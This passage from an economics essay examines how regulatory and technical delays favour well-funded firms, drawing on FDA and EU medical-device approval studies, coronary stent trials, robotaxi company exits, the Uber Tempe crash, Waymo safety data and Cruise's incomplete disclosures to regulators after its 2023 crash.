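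The clinical studies alone can take years. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that had received priority review from the FDA. Their main trials lasted a median of three years, and the longest took about seven.

Europe has no equivalent of the FDA for devices. A company hires a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products, and it may choose any that covers its type of device. Until 2021, the company had to show that the device was safe and performed as intended. It didn't have to prove that the device was effective, as it would in the United States, so a smaller and cheaper trial was usually enough.

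### What the first company pays

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) reports that the first company to take a new kind of device through American approval waits 7.2 months longer than those that follow. In an earlier version, in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), Stern measured the time from application to approval for 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. The FDA files each device under a narrow product code, such as drug-eluting stents (mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug), and her devices fell into 249 codes. She compared the first device in each code with the first one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the pioneer, adjusting for the year, the medical speciality, the firm and its record of approvals, and whether the FDA gave the device priority.

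Stern gives the difference as 34%, but that is a coefficient from a regression of the logarithm of approval time, and it converts to about 40%. The figure in months is unaffected. Nearly all the disadvantage falls on the first device of its kind, whereas with drugs, early entrants get through review slightly faster.

She estimated the cost of the delay in two ways. The first starts from an industry survey that put the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market at $94 million. At an 11.5% cost of capital, tying up that money for another 7.2 months costs about $6.7 million, or 7% of the total. The second estimates lost sales. Medtronic, the largest device maker, earned 38% of its 2013 revenue from products it had launched in the previous three years. If that is typical, losing 7.2 of those 36 months costs a device about 8% of its lifetime revenue.

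The same delay costs a poorly funded company much more. If a company had spent the whole $94 million by the time it applied, the extra months would cost about $4.4 million at an 8% cost of capital and $13.5 million at 25%. Small firms should therefore be more likely to let others go first, and Stern's data on heart devices point that way. Small private firms made between 7% and 17% of the first devices in a code and between 14% and 23% of the later ones, depending on how she treated firms that a larger company later bought. The evidence is thin, because if small firms were just as likely to go first, chance would produce gaps this large about 7% of the time on two of her three definitions and 32% of the time on the third.

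This is close to a direct test of whether delay favours deep pockets, because pioneers and followers sell similar products under the same law. It suggests that richer firms tend to enter first when the wait is longer. Poorer firms can still enter once a pioneer has settled with the FDA what evidence such a device needs. Followers repeat the approval process but get part of the pioneer's work free, which weakens the protection that approval gives the pioneer.

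Rivals may even want the pioneer to succeed. In another chapter, Stern studied the votes of 1,545 outside experts at 110 FDA advisory meetings. Experts with financial ties to industry were 18% more likely to vote for a new device, mainly when it belonged to a competitor of the company that had paid them. Stern suspects they were trying to make approval easier for later products, although people who take industry money may simply be more optimistic about new technology.

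### Unfamiliar technology or unclear rules?

Stern found little support for the idea that pioneers wait longer because reviewers need time to understand something new. She sorted heart devices into eight groups by function. A device can be the first in its product code without being the first in its group. For example, implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, form one group, and a version with two electrodes in the heart received its own code years after the FDA had approved the first defibrillator. The first device in a code waited 5 to 7 months longer, even after she accounted for whether it was also the first in its group. Being first in the group added no measurable delay. With only eight groups, however, that estimate has a margin of error of more than ten months either way, so unfamiliar technology could still matter a good deal.

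Unclear rules seem to matter more. The FDA sometimes publishes guidance stating what it will look for in a type of device. It published guidance for drug-eluting stents only in 2008, after companies had submitted five and it had approved four. Stern compared approval times for four types of heart device, before and after such guidance, with those for similar devices that had none. She found that approval times fell by about six months, or 41%, after guidance.

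That is a large effect to estimate from 64 applications, only 15 of which came after the guidance. The FDA may also have written guidance when it had already learned enough to speed up its reviews. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 because only the quickest approvals among later applications would have appeared in the data yet. All the applications that followed guidance date from 2008 or later, so this bias may make the guidance look more useful than it was.

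Stern's records also omit projects that companies abandoned during trials, when a shortage of money might matter most, because they contain only approved devices. Companies also choose whether to go first, and a small one may hold back because it has no sales force, whatever the FDA does. She did not examine whether longer reviews caught dangerous devices.

Stern retells one case that shows how hard it is to classify a delay. In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. The trial presumably taught doctors something, but the company could have started it earlier if it had known the FDA would want it.

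### Testing longer or releasing sooner: coronary stents

Judging whether longer testing is worth the wait requires comparing similar products under stricter and looser rules. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) does this for coronary stents. It uses monthly prices and quantities from 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in five European countries between 2004 and 2013, along with the trials behind each product.

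| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Products with a published trial before release | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Length of those trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |
| Stents on the market (average) | 11 | 39 |
| Manufacturers on the market (average) | 4 | 21 |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later than in Europe, and four-fifths of the stents sold in Europe never reached the American market. The United States had stricter rules and far fewer manufacturers, although the rules may not be the only reason for the smaller number, since entering the American market also means paying for sales and distribution. The difference was smaller within individual hospitals, with a typical American hospital using stents from three makers and a typical European one using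 stents from five.

European doctors learned from American trials. While a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe increased and became steadier. Stents that were not in an American trial showed neither change. Grennan and Town also found almost no learning from ordinary use. They think this is because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes.

They then built these patterns into a model. Let σ measure how unsure doctors still are about a new stent's quality. After the European trial and T further months of American-style testing,

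σ² = 1 / (1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_E² + T/σ_A²),

where σ_Q measures how much new stents vary in quality, σ_E the noise in the European trial and σ_A the noise in one month of further testing. This is the same rule by which the regulator in Carpenter's model learns about a drug. On their estimates, σ is 0.31 with no trial, 0.19 after the European trial, 0.14 after another year and 0.12 after two, so each month teaches doctors less than the one before. Each month also keeps the stent from patients and costs the company about $1.6 million, and some companies will decide not to enter.

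Grennan and Town found that the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers was greatest when trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American practice was statistically indistinguishable from this policy. Europe could have gained 3% to 7% from more testing, and would have lost 6.4% if the United States had stopped its extra trials.

This is the best evidence in the medical cases that a long delay can be worthwhile, but it is about how well stents work. The comparison can't show the value of basic safety testing, because both systems required similar safety checks and unsafe stents don't seem to have reached either market. The FDA once described twelve devices that Europe had approved and it had not, four of which had seriously harmed patients, but it chose the cases itself, so they may not be typical. The main estimates also hold prices fixed, so they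 leave out anything hospitals would lose if four manufacturers charged higher prices than twenty-one would.

Some of the learning could happen after release. Grennan and Town estimate that the total benefit would rise by 15% to 18% if hospitals tracked outcomes well enough for doctors to learn as much from use as from a trial, at no extra cost. That is an upper limit, but it shows how much the value of a long wait depends on the lack of good data after release.

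### Europe's longer queue

In 2017 the European Union replaced its medical device rules with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which requires more evidence about high-risk devices before and after release. One reason was that PIP, a French company, had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality controls. By Grennan and Town's estimates, asking for more evidence was reasonable, at least for stents. But devices already on sale also needed new certificates, and the notified bodies had to qualify again before they could issue any.

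The European Commission's figures measure the queue for certificates. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, if the manufacturer had applied in time.

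There is much less official information about who suffered from it. Grennan and Town noted that the EU kept no public database of device launches and recalls, so claims about withdrawn products rest mostly on what companies report. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, more than half of the manufacturers that replied said they planned to drop some of their products. The survey recorded plans rather than actual withdrawals, and MedTech Europe was lobbying for changes to the law.

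Interviews for *Navigating Medical Device Certification* are a little more persuasive, because the notified bodies themselves worried about their lack of capacity. Participants also thought that small firms carried a disproportionate burden because they had less in-house knowledge, depended on scarce and expensive consultants, and were less attractive customers for notified bodies. According to the review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the case that the delays reduced innovation rested largely on such testimony until 2026. The review now adds an economic model in which certification uses up patent life. In that model, three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort by about 13%, though the figure depends on the model's assumptions.

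The extended deadlines also favored established manufacturers. They covered devices that already had certificates under the old law, so these manufacturers could keep selling while they waited for new certificates. A start-up with one new product needed a certificate under the new law before it could sell anything, so it earned nothing while it waited. Meanwhile, patients kept receiving devices that notified bodies had certified on thinner evidence under the old law.

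The Commission proposed a revision in December 2025. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists looser classification for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, special pathways for breakthrough devices and predictable timelines for notified bodies. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is to vote in December 2026. The 2017 law stands until Parliament and the member states agree on a text. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned that the member states' version would mean fewer independent checks, which its members sell.

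### Which months teach anyone anything

A month spent waiting for review ties up as much capital as a month in a trial, but it adds no evidence about the device. On the stent estimates, a further year of testing reduces doctors' uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.14, while a year spent waiting for a notified body leaves it at 0.19. Time that a company spends finding out what the regulator wants adds no evidence either. Publishing requirements and adding reviewers could shorten both delays without losing any evidence about safety, and small firms would probably gain most.

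Review can also stop being informative. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied established types of device that the FDA moved into a lower risk class with lighter requirements. Patenting rose, most of all among small firms with little regulatory experience, and severe adverse events did not increase. Adverse events may not have increased partly because American patients can more easily sue over devices that have not gone through full premarket approval, which gave these companies more reason to fear lawsuits. The result applies to devices that regulators already understood well, so it does not support lighter review of the first device of a new kind.

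Those devices still need a trial, and rich companies keep an advantage in running it. In the stent data, the usual follow-up was a year in both groups of trials, so the American trials took longer mainly because they recruited more patients. A company that can pay more hospitals to take part can recruit patients faster and get the same evidence sooner.

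## Robotaxis: which companies could pay for the wait

Robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel, came late mostly because engineers needed time to make them good enough. American federal law doesn't require approval of a self-driving system before it goes on the road, and some states asked companies for almost nothing. The maker of a new medical device, by contrast, has to wait for a regulator as well as for evidence. Robotaxis are therefore closer than medicines or devices to a case of delay caused purely by technical difficulty.

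Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 and turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020. By then Uber, General Motors (GM), Ford and many start-ups had entered the field, and investors were funding companies with no revenue and little prospect of early profit. According to Mobility Engineering's *The Navigator* (2023), most of that funding dried up in the second half of 2022. Dozens of companies, including the self-driving truck developer Aurora, lost 80% to 90% of their market value within a year.

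### Who stayed and who left

| Company | Owner or main backers | Money | Outcome | Stated reason for leaving or changing course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber, later also Toyota, Denso and SoftBank | About $2.5 billion spent | Sold to Aurora, 2020 | Uber wanted to concentrate on becoming profitable |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | Ford promised $1 billion; Volkswagen put in $2.6 billion, including its own self-driving unit | Closed, 2022 | Ford: profit at scale was a long way off |
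| Cruise | GM | Over $10 billion spent | GM stopped funding its robotaxis, 2024 | Time, expense and competition |
| Motional | Hyundai; Aptiv until 2024 | Hyundai put in $1.6 billion in cash at the start and $0.9 billion in 2024 | Paused its services in 2024; planned driverless rides in Las Vegas for 2026 | Aptiv: it would put its capital elsewhere |
| Aurora | Stock market investors | $820 million raised in 2023 alone | Driverless trucks in Texas since 2025 | Trucking was the better first market |
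| Zoox | Amazon, since 2020 | Purchase price about $1.2 billion; later spending unpublished | Public rides in Las Vegas since 2025 | – |
| Waymo | Alphabet (Google's parent) and outside investors | About $27 billion raised since 2020, plus a $5 billion loan | Driverless rides in 15 American cities | – |
| Tesla | Stock market investors | Not published separately | Driverless taxis in Austin and Dallas | – |
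| Pony.ai (China) | Stock market investors, Toyota | Over $1.3 billion before its 2024 listing | Driverless paid rides in four large Chinese cities | – |
| May Mobility | Toyota, NTT and others | $105 million in its 2023 round | Small services run with Lyft, Uber and local transit agencies | – |

The sums are not strictly comparable because some are what an owner spent, others are what a company raised or a buyer paid, and the Uber figure is a press estimate.

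Waymo leads the American field by a wide margin. It raised $16 billion at a $126 billion valuation in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). By early December it was discussing a sale of employees' shares at about $140 billion, according to *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). It was giving 400,000 rides a week in February, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) put the figure above half a million by mid-November.

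Launching a paid service has not ended Waymo's losses. Other Bets, the Alphabet division made up of Waymo and some smaller ventures, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. A robotaxi company has to buy cars and hire staff in every new city, so it needs funding for years after its first paying passenger.

### Rich owners who left

Uber's exit fits the simple argument that long waits favor deep pockets. Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, and then the pandemic took away most of its passengers. In December 2020 it gave its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora in return for a stake. Zoox also fits the argument. Investors valued it at $3.2 billion in 2018, but it ran short of money and sold itself to Amazon two years later for little more than a third of that. The technology survived under a richer owner, and the founders had to sell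 when prices were low, much as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model predicts.

Ford, Volkswagen and GM could all have kept funding robotaxis, and GM is the clearest case. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that GM bought the start-up for $1 billion in 2016, then spent more than $10 billion on it, and was still spending $1.3 billion in 2024. That was nearly a tenth of GM's operating profit for the year. But in November 2023, weeks after Cruise grounded its cars, GM announced a $10 billion share buyback, and in June 2024 it announced another $6 billion. Together, the two buybacks exceeded what GM had spent on Cruise since 2016.

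Alphabet found the cost easier to bear. Without the losses of Other Bets, its operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have been only about 5% higher. It has still shared the cost with outsiders since 2020, and their money isn't especially cheap. Waymo reportedly pays 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate on its loan (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). If the benchmark were 4%, Waymo would pay about $460 million a year in interest. Lenders would presumably have charged much less if Alphabet had guaranteed the debt.

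Greater patience would explain why Alphabet stayed in robotaxis while carmakers left, but only if there is evidence of it besides Alphabet's staying. A separate test is whether the parent company can ignore impatient shareholders. Alphabet can, because its founders hold a majority of its votes. But the Ford family controls 40% of the votes at Ford, and the Porsche and Piëch families hold a majority at Volkswagen. Both companies had about as much protection from the stock market as Alphabet did, and both gave up on Argo. Only GM, which has no controlling family, fits the theory that impatient shareholders forced the exit.

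How much longer an owner expects to wait also matters, and technical progress affects that expectation. Suppose a successful robotaxi business would be worth $100 billion, the company has a one-in-two chance of success, and it must spend $1.3 billion a year until it knows whether it has succeeded. The owner requires a 15% return, close to what Gormsen and Huber found large firms require of new projects.

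| Years still to wait | Required return | Value today of a 50% chance at $100 billion | Value today of the spending | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | $24.9 billion | $4.4 billion | +$20.5 billion |
| 15 | 15% | $6.1 billion | $7.6 billion | –$1.5 billion |
| 15 | 8% | $15.8 billion | $11.1 billion | +$4.6 billion |

The same owner should carry on if the wait is five years and stop if it is fifteen, even though their patience hasn't changed. An owner content with an 8% return should carry on in both cases. From outside, a company close to finishing looks the same as one with a patient owner. Waymo began seven years before GM bought Cruise and was already expanding into new cities when GM left, so its lead could explain much of what looks like Alphabet's patience. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, cited increasing competition as a reason for stopping, at a time when Cruise had only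 one major competitor.

### Quarrels, strategy and crashes

Argo may have closed because its two owners, Ford and Volkswagen, fell out. *AV Life After Argo AI* (Brooke, 2023) reports that insiders blamed the closure mainly on friction between them. Ford said that Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Both could be true, since outsiders had little reason to invest in a company whose owners disagreed about it, especially in 2022. Motional was also owned by two companies, Hyundai and Aptiv. When Aptiv stopped funding it in 2024, Hyundai bought much of Aptiv's stake and put in more money. Two owners can split the cost of a project, but if one stops paying, the project depends on the other being willing to cover all of it.

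In Streetsblog USA's *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign*, the car industry writer Edward Niedermeyer gives a strategic explanation, arguing that self-driving technology appealed to carmakers as a feature for the private cars they sell. Argo was instead building a fleet that needs no human driver but works only in limited areas. Such fleets could reduce the number of cars people buy, so a carmaker had less to gain from them than Alphabet, which sells no cars. This resembles a drug company buying a rival to its own medicine and stopping the trials, though Ford had funded Argo for five years first. GM moved Cruise's engineers onto driving features for its own cars, which fits Niedermeyer's account. But Hyundai and Tesla also sell cars and carried on, and Volkswagen turned to another supplier, Mobileye, for a self-driving van, so the incentive was probably real but can't have been decisive.

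Tesla has paid for the wait differently. For years it has sold drivers a system called Full Self-Driving, which needs constant human supervision, and those sales have helped fund the development of its robotaxi. Niedermeyer says that Argo "did things the right way" and was "kind of punished for it", while Tesla kept selling a product whose name promised more than it could do. He is only one critic of Tesla, but his judgment identifies a real weakness in the idea that long delays favor careful companies, because a company can shorten its time without revenue by selling early.

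Two of the three big exits followed crashes. Uber sold its self-driving unit 33 months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Each crash took the company's cars off the road and lengthened the expected wait while the owner kept paying, which might make a previously willing owner give up. The third company, Argo, closed without a comparable crash.

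There are too few companies to separate these explanations. No company has yet built a large American robotaxi service without a rich owner or investors on the scale of Tesla's, but having that much money was not enough on its own.

Smaller companies have survived by doing less. Aurora put trucks first. May Mobility runs small services and finds many of its passengers through the Lyft and Uber apps, which saves it the cost of building a brand. Such partners can leave, though. Waymo and Uber ended an arrangement of nearly three years in Phoenix in May 2026 (Popa 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*), and Uber is preparing to bring in another driverless partner there. Waymo put the cars back on its own app, but a company without one would have lost its customers. Uber gave away its own robotaxi unit and now gets the cars from other companies, which is an inexpensive way around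 the wait if suppliers keep competing for its passengers.

### What investigators found in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

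The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at about 44 miles an hour. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

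The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its own self-driving system was in control. Volvo ran 20 simulations of the crash for the investigators, and its braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them.

All this left the safety of everyone nearby to the operator in the driver's seat, who was watching a television show on a phone and looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. It also found that Uber had poor procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators badly and had no adequate way to keep them alert during long stretches when nothing happened, failings it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan and no safety manager. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test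 car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The board also criticized Arizona for weak oversight.

None of the missing precautions was expensive for a unit that spent about $2.5 billion in total. In Shavell's theory, companies with too few assets take too little care, but Uber had enough money to watch the footage and didn't. The law also did little to correct this. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Public attention probably hurt Uber more than anything a court did. The company stopped testing for nine months, put a second person back in its cars and left Volvo's braking switched on. Because the NTSB published its findings, every rival could read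 how the crash had happened.

### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

Waymo publishes and regularly updates its own comparison of its cars with human drivers. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had about 182 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the estimated 1,023 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers.

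The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. This weighting matters a great deal, since the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

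Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, dividing it by 0.68, because about 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, where the difference is largest.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the written account of each self-driving crash reported between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes met that standard, including doubtful cases. They then compared the driverless Waymo crashes among that 22% with human crashes in police records from the same urban areas.

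| Crashes with injuries | Waymo's own analysis | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The rates differ because Waymo counts every crash in which anyone alleged an injury, however slight, and raises the human rate to match. Teoh and colleagues excluded the slightest crashes and left the human rate as the police recorded it. These opposite approaches give nearly the same reduction, which is reassuring. For all crashes that a person would have reported, with or without injuries, the reduction was 68%.

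The IIHS check is not fully independent because it uses mileage that Waymo publishes. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, although two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it by discussion. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers only in Austin, but that result is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The institute's president said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

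Part of the advantage comes from a robotaxi having no driver to injure, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. This can't be the main explanation, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, a measure that barely depends on who is inside. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, which other drivers often cause by running into the Waymo. In the IIHS data, Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

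Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles and where California stopped its service in November 2026. Neither allows a precise comparison of deaths, because at the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would have been in only about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, but nobody has good enough mileage data to make that comparison.

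### What is known about Tesla

Tesla doesn't publish comparable data. In July 2026 its head of AI told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.2 over that distance. Even if "notable" covered every injury crash, Tesla's announcement was weak evidence of safety, because an average human driver would have about a 29% chance of driving that far without one.

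Tesla claimed 1 million unsupervised robotaxi miles by early September, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and on December 2 it claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla did not explain whether the larger figure includes supervised trips or testing, Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Without that information, nobody can calculate a crash rate from Tesla's crash reports. In a critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) reads the federal reports as showing that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles and that remote operators intervened in five cases. The claim about crashes may be right, but it depends on the same uncertain mileage. Senators have also asked Tesla to prove its claim that its supervised system for private cars is ten times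 safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). That system has a person at the wheel, so its record would be weak evidence about the safety of a car without one.

Even so, Tesla is becoming an important competitor. According to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, although Waymo still drove seven times as many as Tesla nationally.

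### The records that are missing

Waymo is the only company with a demonstrably good safety record because no other company publishes enough mileage to calculate one. That makes it hard to tell whether safer companies were more likely to survive the wait. The comparison also has survivor bias, since it omits the companies that left, some of them because their cars had crashed.

Suppose ten companies take equal care, and each has a one-in-five chance of a crash bad enough to end its program. On average, two will leave. The other eight will look more careful because their records are clean, though they were only luckier. Waymo's safety advantage, however, has lasted longer than luck would. A 2017 study of Google's cars by Teoh and Kidd found 64% fewer crashes than human drivers had, close to the 68% that the IIHS team found over 50 million miles.

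Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, and 64 for Waymo. Cruise said in the autumn of 2023 that it had driven about 5 million driverless miles. That would make about eight such crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The comparison is rough, because Cruise's mileage is its own rounded figure and some of the difference may come from Cruise driving mostly in San Francisco, where the streets are harder to drive. But even if Cruise had driven twice as far with the same number of crashes, its rate would have been about the same as the human average.

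If that estimate is anywhere near right, the company that disappeared, Cruise, was the weaker of the two leaders, as people who trust long delays to select careful companies would hope. But Cruise had cost its owner more than $10 billion by then, so its record is no evidence that better-funded companies are more careful. Argo's admirers thought it unusually careful, but it closed without leaving a record that could confirm this. Amazon can afford to run Zoox for as long as it likes. The IIHS data list ten Zoox crashes that a person might have reported but no mileage, so outsiders still can't tell whether ten is a good number.

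## Cruise and Waymo: what regulators could see and do

Outsiders often can't tell how safe a robotaxi company is, and in October 2023 neither could the officials overseeing Cruise. Cruise and Waymo both ran large driverless services in San Francisco then, but by late 2026 Waymo had no American rival near its size. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disciplined Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026, which allows a rough comparison of oversight when a company had a strong rival and when it didn't.

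The DMV decides whether a company's cars may drive in California with nobody at the wheel, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may charge passengers. NHTSA, the federal regulator, collects crash reports and oversees recalls. The Los Angeles Times' *The robotaxi revolution is here* (2023) reports that in August 2023, after a fire truck on an emergency call hit a Cruise car carrying a passenger, the DMV ordered the company to halve its fleet.

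### The crash and what Cruise disclosed

The fullest account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to review Cruise's dealings with officials. The firm went through more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after a minor collision, so the car set off again at about 7 miles an hour and dragged her about 20 feet, until it sensed interference with a tire. Otherwise it could have gone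 up to 100 feet, looking for a place to stop.

People at Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, told an internal channel with 77 members that the car seemed to have moved with the woman beneath it, and by 6:45 senior leaders were discussing it. The leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and they left their public statement as it was. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, and several outlets published this.

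| Audience on October 3 | What Cruise gave them | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second video ending before the dragging | Nothing about the dragging |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The full 45-second video over a failing connection, then a copy at 1:40 p.m. | Found the dragging in the copy |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Probably the full video, with interruptions | According to the DMV, the footage ended at the first stop |
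| City police, fire and transport officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, uninterrupted | Noticed the second movement and asked about it |
| CPUC, by phone | A summary without the dragging | Received the video on October 19 |

The city officials could have understood what had happened without special expertise if the video had played properly. Cruise planned to play the video at every meeting and wait for questions. While preparing for NHTSA, a company lawyer had described the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it with the regulators. According to one interviewee, a participant said after the DMV meeting that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

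Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the agency required a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the people who checked it didn't add the dragging. Ten days after the crash, he filed a second report saying there was nothing to update. Only the third report, in November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward, and Cruise added that at GM's urging, after the DMV had acted.

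Cruise was no more careful with its cars than with its reports. On October 3 its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the fault. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the evidence did not justify grounding the fleet. The cars kept carrying passengers for three more weeks, though Cruise could easily have afforded to stop them. In November it recalled 950 cars to install software that would have kept the car still on October 2.

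### How officials found out

The public learned of the dragging on October 6, when *Forbes* quoted Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On October 10 the DMV asked Cruise for a longer video. Three days later Cruise showed it a video without the camera angles that most clearly recorded the impact and the dragging. Cruise sent the original only after officials objected. At a meeting on October 16, DMV and highway patrol officials accused the company of having misled them. That evening a Cruise vice president wrote to colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipated".

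NHTSA had the same problem. When it opened an investigation that day into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. It cited the car's behavior and said Cruise had hindered the agency's assessment of the risk by failing to mention the dragging. Days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide.

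The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. That last finding is the weakest part of its report, because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM and it interviewed no regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not discuss GM's. According to Fortune (2024), the firm also could not establish what Cruise's remote assistants had seen that night. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

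The damaging messages in the report are much more credible than its exoneration, because the clients who commissioned it did not want those messages published. A bankrupt start-up would probably not have paid for such a review, just as a bankrupt Merck would have had fewer lawyers reading its files. Cruise's money did not prevent its failings, but it made them easier to document afterwards.

The fines were small:

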